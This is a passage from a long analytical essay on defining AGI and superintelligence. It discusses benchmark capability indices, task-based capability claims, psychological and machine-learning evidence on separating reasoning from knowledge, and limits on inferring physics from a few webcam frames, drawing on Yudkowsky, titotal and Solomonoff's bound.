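The number a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 73% on the first and 27% on the second, and one with a capability of 160 about 88% and 50%. We can therefore estimate a model's score on a benchmark it has never taken if other models have taken it. In the investigation of Anthropic, METR used the company's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the result that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

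Dhar and colleagues doubt that scores move together closely enough. They found that a model with a higher score on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena, where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Both findings could be right. Newer models may beat older ones at nearly everything, while the order among models of the same age varies from test to test. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better across a primary school, because they are older and have had more schooling, but within a single class foot size barely predicts reading ability.

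A correlation between test scores does not prove that one underlying ability produces them all. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman explained the correlation between people's test scores by a general factor. Another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, pointed out that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small, independent abilities and different tests shared some of them. If there are 100 equally important, independent abilities and each test uses 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 0.5 without any general ability.

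An index can be useful for prediction whichever of them was right, but one should trust it only within limits. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating METR's horizons from Epoch's index greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about work inside the companies, which is messier than benchmark tasks.

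The index is even less reliable for the AD 600 genius. Epoch fits it to models that have all read an enormous amount, so we can't infer from it whether scores would still correlate in a system that reasoned superbly and knew almost nothing. The genius's results on mathematics would probably predict far too high a score in medicine. A defender of general intelligence can measure what the genius would learn instead of what it knows, but that takes a different kind of test.

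### What a system would do

A fast learner may be intelligent before its first lesson, just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water. Both claims describe dispositions. The claim about the learner can be restated in terms of tasks by saying that the system would master task X within time T, given data D.

Carnap noticed that such claims are hard to define. Suppose "soluble" means "if anyone puts it in water, it dissolves", and that, as in elementary logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. Then a wooden match that burned up yesterday was soluble, because nobody ever put it in water. To avoid this result, we need to say that a lump of sugar *would* dissolve in water, which requires evidence about what would happen to a lump that stays dry.

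For sugar, the evidence comes from other lumps in the same bag. For software, it can come from teaching an exact copy. If the copy passes a chemistry exam after a day with a textbook, the original would probably pass too. (Engineers should repeat the test with several copies if the system makes random choices.)

Failure is harder to interpret because the test set-up may have caused it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on an ARC-AGI-3 game until it could keep its earlier reasoning. Similarly, a sugar lump sealed in wax stays whole in water, though the sugar is still soluble. Before concluding that a system couldn't learn chemistry, one should check that nothing prevented it from using the book.

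What a pass shows depends heavily on the values of T and D. Passing after a day with a textbook is good evidence that a system studies well, but little evidence that it could work out chemistry from raw measurements, because the textbook already contains most of what it would have to discover.

### Comparing the definitions

Task-based claims are one of several ways to state capability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares several families of AGI definitions by how well each would serve as a public standard, so that independent judges could agree on whether a system has met it. A definition could therefore score low and still describe intelligence accurately.

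| Family | Can be tested | Requires breadth | States whether autonomy is needed | Names the comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming humans at tasks | partly | low | low | low | low |
| Replacing human labour | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Levels of AGI | partly | high | high | partly | partly |
| Matching an educated adult's abilities | high | high | partly | high | partly |
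| Efficient learning | high | high | partly | high | partly |

A sixth position is that no shared definition is available or even desirable. It scores low on testability, and the other criteria don't apply because it sets no threshold.

The paper then applies these families to a claim reconstructed from debates of 2023 to 2025, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the first family supports the claim, and only if we accept that the chosen tasks are broad enough. The same systems fail the standard of matching an educated adult's whole range of abilities, mainly because their long-term memory is poor. Whether they meet the standard of replacing labour is unclear without evidence about jobs.

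One author chose the definitions and gave all the marks, and nobody has yet tested whether other judges would give the same marks. The author admits this and adds that people with other purposes should weigh the criteria differently. For instance, someone who wants an early warning of danger may reasonably accept some false alarms.

Supporters of task-based claims should be concerned by the low marks in the first row, because anyone who picks the tasks after seeing the results can make almost any system look superhuman. Their position is still better than the sixth, since they give up the general word but keep the threshold.

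A lot of money depended on the term "AGI" in the partnership that OpenAI and Microsoft began in 2019, and it was apparently up to OpenAI to decide whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any such declaration, because some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. In April 2026 they amended the terms again so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. The public documents give no reason for this change, but fixed terms are easier to apply than a disputed definition.

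### A claim that someone could test

Suppose that somebody points to a machine and says, "This system is superintelligent but knows nothing." To turn this into a task-based claim, the speaker has to fill in what the sentence leaves out. Here is one way to do it, with invented figures:

- *Stage of the system:* a trained model, before anyone has deployed it.
- *Information supplied:* in training, only texts written before AD 600 and a course in modern English; afterwards, twenty medical textbooks.
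- *Access:* no internet, laboratory or teacher.
- *Time:* 48 hours with the books.
- *Task:* diagnosing 200 written cases that independent examiners chose in advance and kept secret.
- *Human comparison:* the median score of 50 practising doctors who have the same books.

The claim might then read: "After 48 hours with these books and no other help, this model will diagnose the 200 cases at least 10 percentage points more accurately than the median doctor." If the median doctor scores 80% and the model scores 90%, the model has met the standard. With 200 cases, chance could easily move the model's score by about four points either way, so a ten-point lead would be fairly convincing.

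Changing one item can change the answer. If the model gets no time with the books, the claim is almost certainly false, because the model has no information about bacteria. If it gets a laboratory instead of the books, it has to discover the facts the books contain, and 48 hours is barely enough to grow the cultures. If the claim is about a learning algorithm that has seen no data, someone first has to supply the data it needs to learn a language. The original sentence could have meant any of these.

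The speaker may fairly object that "superintelligent" meant much more than being good at medicine, and no list of successes in particular subjects can show that a system is superintelligent in "nearly all domains". But the examiners could ask other people to compile a long list of domains, draw 30 at random, and run a similar test in each. A system that could pass in only 90% of the listed domains would have about a 4% chance of passing all 30, so a perfect record would be good evidence that the system could pass in more than 90% of them. It would not be evidence about domains that nobody had thought to list.

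## Whether reasoning ability can be separated from knowledge

The medical test assumes that a model trained only on texts from before AD 600 could become a superb reasoner. People who define intelligence as success or as speed of learning tend to assume that reasoning can be separated from knowledge to this degree. Those who count knowledge as part of intelligence often doubt it. If the doubters are right, a superintelligence that knows little may be logically possible but impossible to build.

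Finding people or machines that are better at reasoning than at recall is enough to show that the two abilities are distinct, but it takes much more to show that reasoning could be superhuman with almost no knowledge. Distinct things can still depend on each other. Doctors can measure how well the heart and the lungs each work, for example, but neither organ lasts long without the other.

### Evidence from people

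Cattell and his former student John Horn had two main grounds for distinguishing fluid from crystallized intelligence. Scores on puzzles with unfamiliar patterns, which test fluid intelligence, correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on vocabulary and general information, which test crystallized intelligence. The two abilities also age differently. By a common estimate, fluid ability peaks at about 27, while crystallized ability rises or holds steady until about 65.

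Horn illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra can call the number of one-legged patients x and calculate x + 2 × (100 − x)/2 = 100. A boy who has never learned algebra might notice that half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none. That averages one shoe each, the same as the one-legged patients, so the answer is 100. Horn argued that the boy solves the puzzle by fluid ability alone, but the boy also has to know that the other patients have two legs, which the puzzle doesn't mention.

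Other reasoning tests have the same problem to some degree. In *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) chose figure puzzles because these depend less on culture and schooling than word or number puzzles do. They note, however, that no test of fluid ability is entirely free of these influences. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that many everyday tasks mix fluid ability with acquired knowledge. Naming as many animals as possible in a minute, for example, requires both a vocabulary and quick access to it.

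People who do well on reasoning tests usually do well on knowledge tests too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) combined 60 articles and found an average correlation of .52 to .66, depending on the statistical model, but that average covers many abilities, including spatial reasoning and processing speed. In a technical supplement, Bryan and Mayer also report an analysis that yields one factor for reasoning and one for knowledge, with a correlation of .71 between them. They had to leave out two abilities to get this result, including crystallized intelligence itself, so the knowledge factor rests on reading, writing and retrieval from long-term memory, and the figure is only a rough guide.

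A correlation of .71 still allows exceptions. Suppose both abilities follow a bell curve. Someone three standard deviations above average in reasoning, about one person in 740, would on average be 2.1 standard deviations above average in knowledge. About one in 800 of these reasoners would know less than the average person. The correlation is also limited evidence about a mind with a completely different upbringing, because nearly everyone who takes these tests has grown up in a society that teaches its children.

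Psychologists also disagree about whether fluid or crystallized ability is closer to general intelligence, the common factor that Spearman proposed. According to *More than just 1 g*, the standard view favours fluid ability, which some researchers cannot distinguish statistically from the general factor, but another line of research favours crystallized ability. The AD 600 genius looks much more intelligent on the first view than on the second.

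### Whether reasoning builds knowledge or needs it

Cattell explained the correlation by what he called investment. People use their fluid ability to learn, so those who have more of it build up more knowledge over the years. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* describes a version in which reasoning ability may be useless for building knowledge unless the person applies it to learning. The AD 600 genius would be an extreme case, with vast ability but little to learn from until given access to a library.

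According to investment theory, reasoning comes first and knowledge follows, which is consistent with the idea of a superintelligence that lacks knowledge of the world. The evidence for the theory is mixed. Scherrer and colleagues reviewed eight studies that followed young people over time and called the results largely inconclusive. In their own study of 341 German pupils, reasoning scores at the start of a school year did not significantly predict how much knowledge the pupils gained that year. One school year may be too short, since the studies that did find an effect often lasted two years or more.

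Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, compared investment theory with two rivals. They tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Their model of growth has the form

change in vocabulary = β × earlier vocabulary + γ × earlier reasoning,

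with a matching equation for the change in reasoning. The number γ measures how far one ability helps the other to grow. Investment theory predicts that reasoning helps vocabulary but not the reverse. A theory on which one general ability drives everything predicts no direct help in either direction. A third theory, mutualism, predicts help in both directions, and it fitted the data far better than the other two. People with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners improved more at vocabulary.

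This finding is a problem for anyone who thinks a mind could develop superb reasoning before learning about the world. But it rests on two tests, each taken twice, and a third factor, such as a habit of reading, might improve both scores. A large vocabulary might also help reasoning because words are tools for thought, rather than because of the facts that come with them, and the AD 600 genius already has those tools.

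As individuals age, changes in their fluid ability and knowledge are closely linked. The Max Planck Society's *People with less memory loss in old age gain more knowledge* describes a study of 5,566 Americans and 3,320 Swedes, some of whom researchers followed for 18 years. Those who lost the most fluid ability also gained the least knowledge. The averages for the two abilities diverge with age, which had seemed to be the best evidence that they are independent. Perhaps learning requires fluid ability, or perhaps both depend on brain health. If the second explanation is right, the link may not apply to machines, which can store facts in one place and do their searching in another.

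### Chess masters

Chess seems to be a game of pure reasoning, so it is a good test of how much of an expert's skill is knowledge. After seeing a position from a real game for about five seconds, masters can rebuild it almost perfectly, while good amateurs replace about half the pieces and novices about eight. Chase and Simon (1973) report that the masters did not have better memory in general, since they did no better than weaker players when experimenters put the same pieces on random squares. In related experiments, masters and novices alike could replace only three or four pieces of a random position.

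A chess master sees a position from a real game as a handful of familiar groups of pieces, while a novice sees two dozen separate pieces. A master has memorized an estimated 50,000 such groups. Later researchers pooled the experiments and found that strong players usually keep a small advantage even when the pieces are placed at random. That fits the explanation, because a master who knows so many patterns will recognize a few that occur by chance.

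These patterns help masters to play as well as to remember. According to *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), recognition explains how skilled players can play fairly well in fast games, which leave little time to look ahead, while searching through possible moves contributes more in slow games. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. Much of their apparent advantage in calculation therefore comes from knowing which moves are worth considering.

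A critic of the AD 600 genius example could say that the apparent reasoning power of scientists and doctors, like that of chess masters, is mostly stored patterns. This seems largely true of people, who have slow brains and can't examine many possibilities. A machine can examine far more, so it might make up for missing patterns by searching more possibilities, or work out the patterns itself.

### AlphaGo Zero

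AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, combined search with learning. Like its successor AlphaZero, it started with only the rules. For each position, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure then explored how the game might continue, concentrating on the moves the network rated highly. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. The improved network then made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. The program began with random moves and played about 29 million games against itself in 40 days.

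This is a clean case of what Cotton-Barratt calls the knowledge production loop, in which a system thinks or acts, stores what it finds, and thinks better as a result. His definitions of the two kinds of intelligence are also easy to apply here, because engineers can switch the search off and rate the network by itself. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give these ratings on the Elo scale, which predicts the results of games from the difference between two players:

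| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The program's crystallized intelligence is its network's Elo rating of 3,055, and its fluid intelligence is the 2,130 points that search adds. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 points below its opponent should win about one game in 200,000. Without search, the network still played almost as well as the program that had beaten a European champion two years earlier.

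Reasoning and knowledge are clearly distinct in AlphaGo Zero, but its search was of little use without its knowledge. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead involves nearly four billion sequences. During self-play the program ran only 1,600 simulations per move. These were enough because its network guided the search toward promising moves. On the first day of training, the program used the same search procedure but played like a beginner.

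AlphaGo Zero is evidence that a powerful reasoner needs some kind of knowledge, but it also shows that this knowledge need not come from outside the system. None of what it learned was knowledge about the world. Which Go moves win follows entirely from the rules, just as the theorems of geometry follow from its axioms. Crystallized intelligence is therefore different from world knowledge. A system could store a vast number of results in logic, mathematics and games without knowing anything about bacteria.

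### Why the world is harder than Go

AlphaGo Zero could produce its own knowledge because it had three advantages that a doctor lacks. Its program included the exact rules, so it could work out the result of any move without making it. It could easily play millions of games. And every game ended with a definite winner, which showed whether it had played well.

No known set of rules predicts what a drug will do to a patient. Engineers could build a simulated patient, but it would be accurate only if they already understood the disease. A system that practised on an inaccurate simulation would become very good at treating the simulated patient, but not necessarily real ones. The alternative is to try the drug on real people, which is slow, expensive and dangerous, and the result may still be unclear because many patients would recover without the drug.

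This objection also applies to MuZero, a later DeepMind program that matched AlphaZero's strength at Go, chess and shogi without using the rules in its planning. MuZero learned to predict the results of its moves by playing an immense number of games in a program that applied the rules correctly. A system that learned medicine this way would need a comparable amount of experience with patients.

Mathematics is closer to Go, since a computer can check each step of a formal proof. A system with no facts might therefore become a superhuman mathematician, much as AlphaGo Zero became a superhuman Go player. In early 2025 Cotton-Barratt thought that language models were only on the verge of completing the loop for knowledge in general, because feedback was unclear and there were so many things to try.

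### Small language models

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has proposed separating reasoning from knowledge. In June 2025 he described a "cognitive core", a language model with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) that gives up as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible to gain capability. It wouldn't store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, 9 September 1087, but it would vaguely recognize his name and could look up the date. In a podcast interview that October he suggested that today's models memorize too much and might reason better with less memory.

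Two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 give some idea of how far this separation can go. Both are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and users can choose how much effort they make. OpenAI's model card gives these scores, all without tools:

| Test | gpt-oss-20b (21 billion parameters) | gpt-oss-120b (117 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 mathematics contest, low effort | 37.1% | 50.4% |
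| AIME 2025 mathematics contest, high effort | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 6.7% | 16.8% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects, high effort | 85.3% | 90.0% |

The larger model has more than five times as many parameters. At high effort, the two models did almost equally well in mathematics, but the larger one answered two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly. Recall of obscure facts evidently depends much more on a model's size than skill at contest mathematics does.

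The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, is not knowledge-poor in the sense used here, however. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because strong models got them wrong, so a low score is compatible with knowing a great deal. The model's 85.3% on MMLU, which includes law, medicine and history, is better than most educated adults could manage. It also lacks an ability that Karpathy wanted, to recognize when it doesn't know something. On SimpleQA it gave a wrong answer 91.4% of the time and almost never declined to answer.

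The scores also show a weakness in Cotton-Barratt's definitions. If low effort stands in for "a small amount of thought", thinking harder raises the smaller model's mathematics score by 54.6 points and the larger model's by only 42.1, so the smaller model has more fluid intelligence under these definitions. But it gains more mainly because it starts lower and both models finish close to full marks. A system can gain a lot because it thinks well or because it has few ready answers, so gains are comparable only between systems that start from a similar level.

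### What models learn from text

A language model learns facts and reasoning skills from the same documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which documents contribute to each. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced the models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line.

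The most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. For the mathematical problems, the figures were about 7% and zero. The influential documents for these problems tended to show how to do that kind of problem, for example with a formula or computer code, and the same document often helped with many problems of one kind. The models seem to have learned procedures from these documents, not just copied results.

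This supports the idea that reasoning doesn't depend on particular facts. A page that explains slopes would be equally useful if the Danube flowed through Spain. But it also means the models learned to reason from millions of pages by people who already knew how. Ruis and colleagues looked only at elementary mathematics, where procedures are easy to separate from facts. This is harder in medicine, where the procedure for diagnosing a fever includes many facts about fevers.

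### Puzzle worlds without facts

Artificial worlds let researchers study reasoning in a system that has no knowledge of the real world. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, trained a small network on puzzles similar to Sudoku. The solver fills in a six-by-six grid so that every row and column contains each number from 1 to 6 once. Each "world" adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One rule might forbid repeated numbers on a diagonal, and another might require each number in row 6 to be three more than the number in the same column of row 1, counting round from 6 back to 1.

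The network trained on a million puzzles from 500 worlds. One version got no information about the extra rules and had to guess them from the puzzle, one got a short symbolic description of them, and one got two solved puzzles from the same world. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each version solved completely:

| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Two examples |
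|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Rules from two groups that never occurred together in training | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had occurred together in pairs | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with parts that had never occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

In the fourth test, the network might have seen rows 1 and 6 linked by a difference of one or two, and other rows linked by a difference of three, but never rows 1 and 6 linked by a difference of three. In the last test, it had seen linked rows and rules about columns, but never linked columns.

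The network handled new arrangements of familiar material almost perfectly but did much worse when the pieces had never appeared together. In the last test, it did worse with an accurate description of the rules than with no information. Gangloff and Hůla think the network had come to depend on the description. A network that always receives the rules never has to work them out from the grid, so it has no other method when it can't interpret the description. To test this, they blanked out the description in half the training puzzles. The score in the last test rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, while the score on new combinations of familiar rules fell only from 98.3% to 96.5%.

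This slightly supports Karpathy's suspicion that a system may reason better if it can't always rely on being told. The other results support his critics, since the network's ability to handle new rules depended heavily on which structures it had already seen. None of those structures was a fact about our world, so the experiment suggests that reasoning needs wide experience but doesn't show that the experience must be of our world. It would be rash to generalize much further, because the network had only about a million parameters, and Gangloff and Hůla did not test language models or any system that reasons in explicit steps.

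### Losing facts and never having them

A system may need knowledge of the world to learn to reason but not to reason afterwards, much as a stone arch needs a wooden frame until the last stone is in place and then stands by itself. A language model could learn to follow an argument by reading about real wars, illnesses and lawsuits, and keep the skill after engineers had removed the facts.

A successful cognitive core would be a knowledge-poor system that reasons well, so it would show that such systems can exist, at least at the level of reasoning it reached. It would not show that a learning algorithm could reach the same level without ever having had the facts. Engineers might also be wrong about what they had removed, because a model that no longer states a fact may still use it.

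Keeping facts out from the start is a stricter test. Some researchers train models only on old text, and some developers filter dangerous subjects out of the training data, but both kinds of model still learn an enormous amount about people and objects. To produce a mind with no facts, engineers would have to train a system from the beginning only on proofs, computer programs and invented worlds. They could then give it unfamiliar problems that state everything needed to solve them, and compare it with a system of the same size trained on internet text. AlphaGo Zero passed a test of this sort for a single game, and Gangloff and Hůla's network partly passed one for a small family of puzzles.

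The AD 600 genius doesn't need to meet such a strict standard. Its training data could include stories, recipes, accounts of quarrels and harvests, and a good deal of Greek geometry, which might supply most of the support that reasoning needs. The practical obstacle may be that far less text survives from before 600 than developers use to train a modern model. They would probably have to make up the difference with mathematics, code and games, while making sure that these contained no facts from after 600.

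## How much a strong reasoner could infer from little data

If engineers built a system that reasoned superbly but knew very little, how long it stayed ignorant would depend on how much it could infer from the data it received. If it could work out the laws of physics from a few photographs, its ignorance would hardly matter, because it would end soon after the system got access to a camera.

### "That Alien Message"

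Yudkowsky defended something close to this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. The story is set in a world where the average person would have an IQ of 140 on our scale and people as smart as Einstein are fairly common. One night the stars begin to flicker. About once a second, a single star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so Earth receives a stream of bits.

People soon find patterns in the stream. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, and each group seems to consist of four 8-bit numbers. After about four and a half hours, the stream starts to roughly repeat itself, as the scan of a picture does when it moves to the next row. The message is a grid 512 cells wide and 256 high. It takes a month and a half to arrive and contains 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte.

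After years of work, the scientists are left with two theories: that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by simple rules. It is easy to invent a complicated theory that fits data one has already seen, so the scientists show only the first 32 rows to brilliant students and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid begins to arrive, and its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the leading automaton theories. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

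Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using all the information his senses gave him. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would be directly considering the theory as a hypothesis, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that one frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

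Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what anyone can infer. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. If a theory takes 8,000 bits to write down and starts with a probability of about 2^(−8000), it takes roughly 8,000 perfectly informative bits to make the theory likely. A small webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits. Most of those are redundant or irrelevant to physics, but Yudkowsky thinks people who appeal to the limit wrongly assume that humans must come close to it.

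### Three frames of a falling apple

The blogger titotal, who has a PhD in computational physics, examined the claim about the apple in detail. titotal takes it to mean that Newton's law of gravity would be near the top of the superintelligence's list of hypotheses after three frames, and that general relativity would have a fairly high probability after one frame each of an apple and some grass. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, though titotal says other readers understood him the same way.

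titotal grants that the first few images would teach the system a great deal. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the pattern near the middle of the red patch would move further than the pattern near its edges. Some of the pattern would disappear on one side, and new pattern would appear on the other. From this the system might infer a solid object in three-dimensional space. A third frame would suggest that objects can accelerate. But after that, each frame would add less and less, because it would mostly repeat what the system had already seen. The number of bits in an image can also be misleading, since a 400-megapixel photograph taken in the dark with the lens cap on contains almost no useful information.

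Three frames could reveal very little about relativity, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and somebody drops the apple at the first frame. By the third, 1/15 of a second later, it has fallen ½ × 9.8 × (1/15)² metres, or about 2.2 cm. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes the predictions of Newton's theory by about GM/(rc²), or 7 parts in 10 billion, where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over 2.2 cm, the two theories' predictions differ by about 1.5 × 10^(−11) metres, which is less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the difference is more than 60 million times smaller than a pixel.

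By Bayes' rule, the frames change the odds between two theories only if the theories give the frames different probabilities:

P(E | frames) / P(N | frames) = [P(E) / P(N)] × [P(frames | E) / P(frames | N)].

Here E is general relativity and N is Newton's theory. They predict almost the same pixels, so the last ratio is almost 1 and the odds barely change from the prior odds. If general relativity takes 20 more bits to describe (an invented figure), it starts out about a million times less probable than Newton's theory and remains so after the third frame.

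This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since a system can consider a theory that it thinks improbable. But the footage of the apple then contributes little. An ideal predictor gives some probability to every computable hypothesis before it has seen anything, and a mathematician could write down Einstein's equations without seeing an apple fall. Having the right hypothesis is also of little use without evidence that favors it. In the first century BC the Roman writer Varro suggested that creatures too small to see breed in swamps and cause disease. The AD 600 genius could have read him and still have had little reason to prefer his guess to its many rivals.

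### Whether the apple points to Newton

titotal argues that even Newton's theory would be hard to reach. It says that all masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side fall in the same direction and not towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10^(−12) newtons. With no other forces, each would move just over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is more than ten times smaller, apparently because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass, but no webcam could see either distance.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

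A system that saw only the apple fall could explain it in many ways besides Newton's. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. To prefer Newton's explanation, the system would have to postulate something outside the picture about 10^25 times as heavy as anything in it. Even then, it couldn't tell from the frames that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Seeing grass would not help much, because its shape depends on its density and the structure of its cells, which a webcam can't see.

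Einstein's route to general relativity began with the observation that acceleration feels just like gravity. A reasoner on the spaceship that noticed it couldn't tell the two apart would have one of his main ideas. So the ambiguity that prevents the system from settling on Newton's theory of gravity might prompt it to think of Einstein's, which is some support for Yudkowsky's weaker claim.

One reader who commented on titotal's post thought that titotal was imagining a clever physics student and should have imagined something closer to AIXI. The reader guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, whereas an image can provide a couple of megabytes, so the data might be more than enough. Another reader answered that the laws are the short part of the hypothesis, which also has to specify a camera, on a planet the size of the Earth, with apples, in order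 to predict the pixels. An ideal predictor might therefore prefer stranger laws that made the picture easier to describe. The first reader guessed that a megabyte might be enough for the extra description.

Readers also questioned whether Newton's theory should be favored from the start. Its equation looks simpler to us, but it might not to a mind that found curved geometry as natural as flat geometry. One reader added that titotal had confused a theory that is easy to compute with one that is short to write down. titotal replied that general relativity is a natural idea for someone who knows about electromagnetism and special relativity, as Einstein did, but that three frames provide no knowledge of either. This seems right, because "things accelerate downwards at a constant rate" is shorter than both theories and predicts the pixels in those frames just as well.

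titotal revealed that both pictures in the post were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's law of gravitation. One reader replied that the system could still search for universes containing someone who makes pictures of apples. Perhaps AIXI could, but a physical machine could examine only a tiny fraction of the possible universes. Another reader asked titotal whether the argument was about AIXI or a physical machine, which matters because nobody can build AIXI.

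### Solomonoff's bound

For the ideal case there is a theorem. Ray Solomonoff invented the method of prediction that AIXI uses, and in 1978 he proved a limit on its errors. The predictor watches a stream of bits and before each one gives a probability, p, that it will be a 1. Let q be the true probability given everything so far, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. Then

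the expected sum of (p − q)² over the whole stream ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K.

If K is 8,000, the limit is 0.3466 × 8,000, or about 2,800. An error of 0.1, such as predicting 60% when the true probability is 70%, adds 0.01 to the sum. On average, the predictor therefore makes at most about 280,000 errors of that size or larger, however long the stream continues. That is less than 4% of the bits in one small webcam frame. If the program needs an extra megabyte to describe the camera and its surroundings, the limit rises to about 2.8 million, and errors of 0.1 could occur on every bit of about 38 frames, or a little over a second of video.

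These numbers make Yudkowsky's optimism look quite reasonable, but the theorem guarantees less than it may seem to. It limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so some may come years later, when something new happens in front of the camera. It also applies only to predictions of the stream, not to beliefs about what produces it. A predictor that sees only falling apples can make almost no errors while assigning general relativity a tiny probability. It would have to improve its theory of gravity only if somebody pointed the camera through a good telescope at Mercury, whose orbit differs slightly from what Newton's theory predicts.

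Like AIXI, the predictor is uncomputable, because no general method can determine whether a program will eventually produce output or run forever without producing any. Practical systems can try only a small share of the possible programs, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### What reasoning cannot supply

Solomonoff's bound compares predictions with the true probabilities, not with outcomes. If a coin is fair, the ideal predictor assigns heads a 50% probability before each toss and has no error by this measure, but it can't predict how the coin will land.

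In practice, chaos makes much of the world hard to predict from limited data. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines chaotic systems as those in which uncertainty grows exponentially. The weather is the standard example. Simulations of the atmosphere are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than historical averages for the same place. A more intelligent forecaster with better instruments would still be limited by this growth in uncertainty. If forecast errors for a system double every day, measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days of useful forecasts, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds only about twenty.

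One can't remove the uncertainty completely, because every instrument has finite precision and quantum mechanics also sets a limit. Simpler chaotic systems have predictable statistics, which is why we know that July will be warmer than January. In other systems even the statistics change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. They admit that no one knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, although single neurons can be.

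Other facts, such as the course of the Danube, are easy to observe but impossible to deduce from the laws of physics. A system that has received no information about the river, directly or indirectly, can only guess its course.

Rival explanations are a subtler problem, because they can persist even with a lot of data. By the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Zahavy (2026) explains in *LLMs can't jump* that they were so confident in Newton that they blamed an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. This was sensible, since similar reasoning about the orbit of Uranus had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. A hidden planet also takes few bits to describe, because seven numbers are enough to specify its mass and orbit.

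General relativity accounted for the discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit without a new planet. But astronomers already knew that number, and Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) stresses that physicists gave more weight to a prediction about something nobody had yet measured. Einstein's theory implied that the Sun bends starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives, and Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues tested this during an eclipse in 1919. A system can't replace that kind of observation, however intelligent it is, but it can tell people what to observe, which may save them decades.

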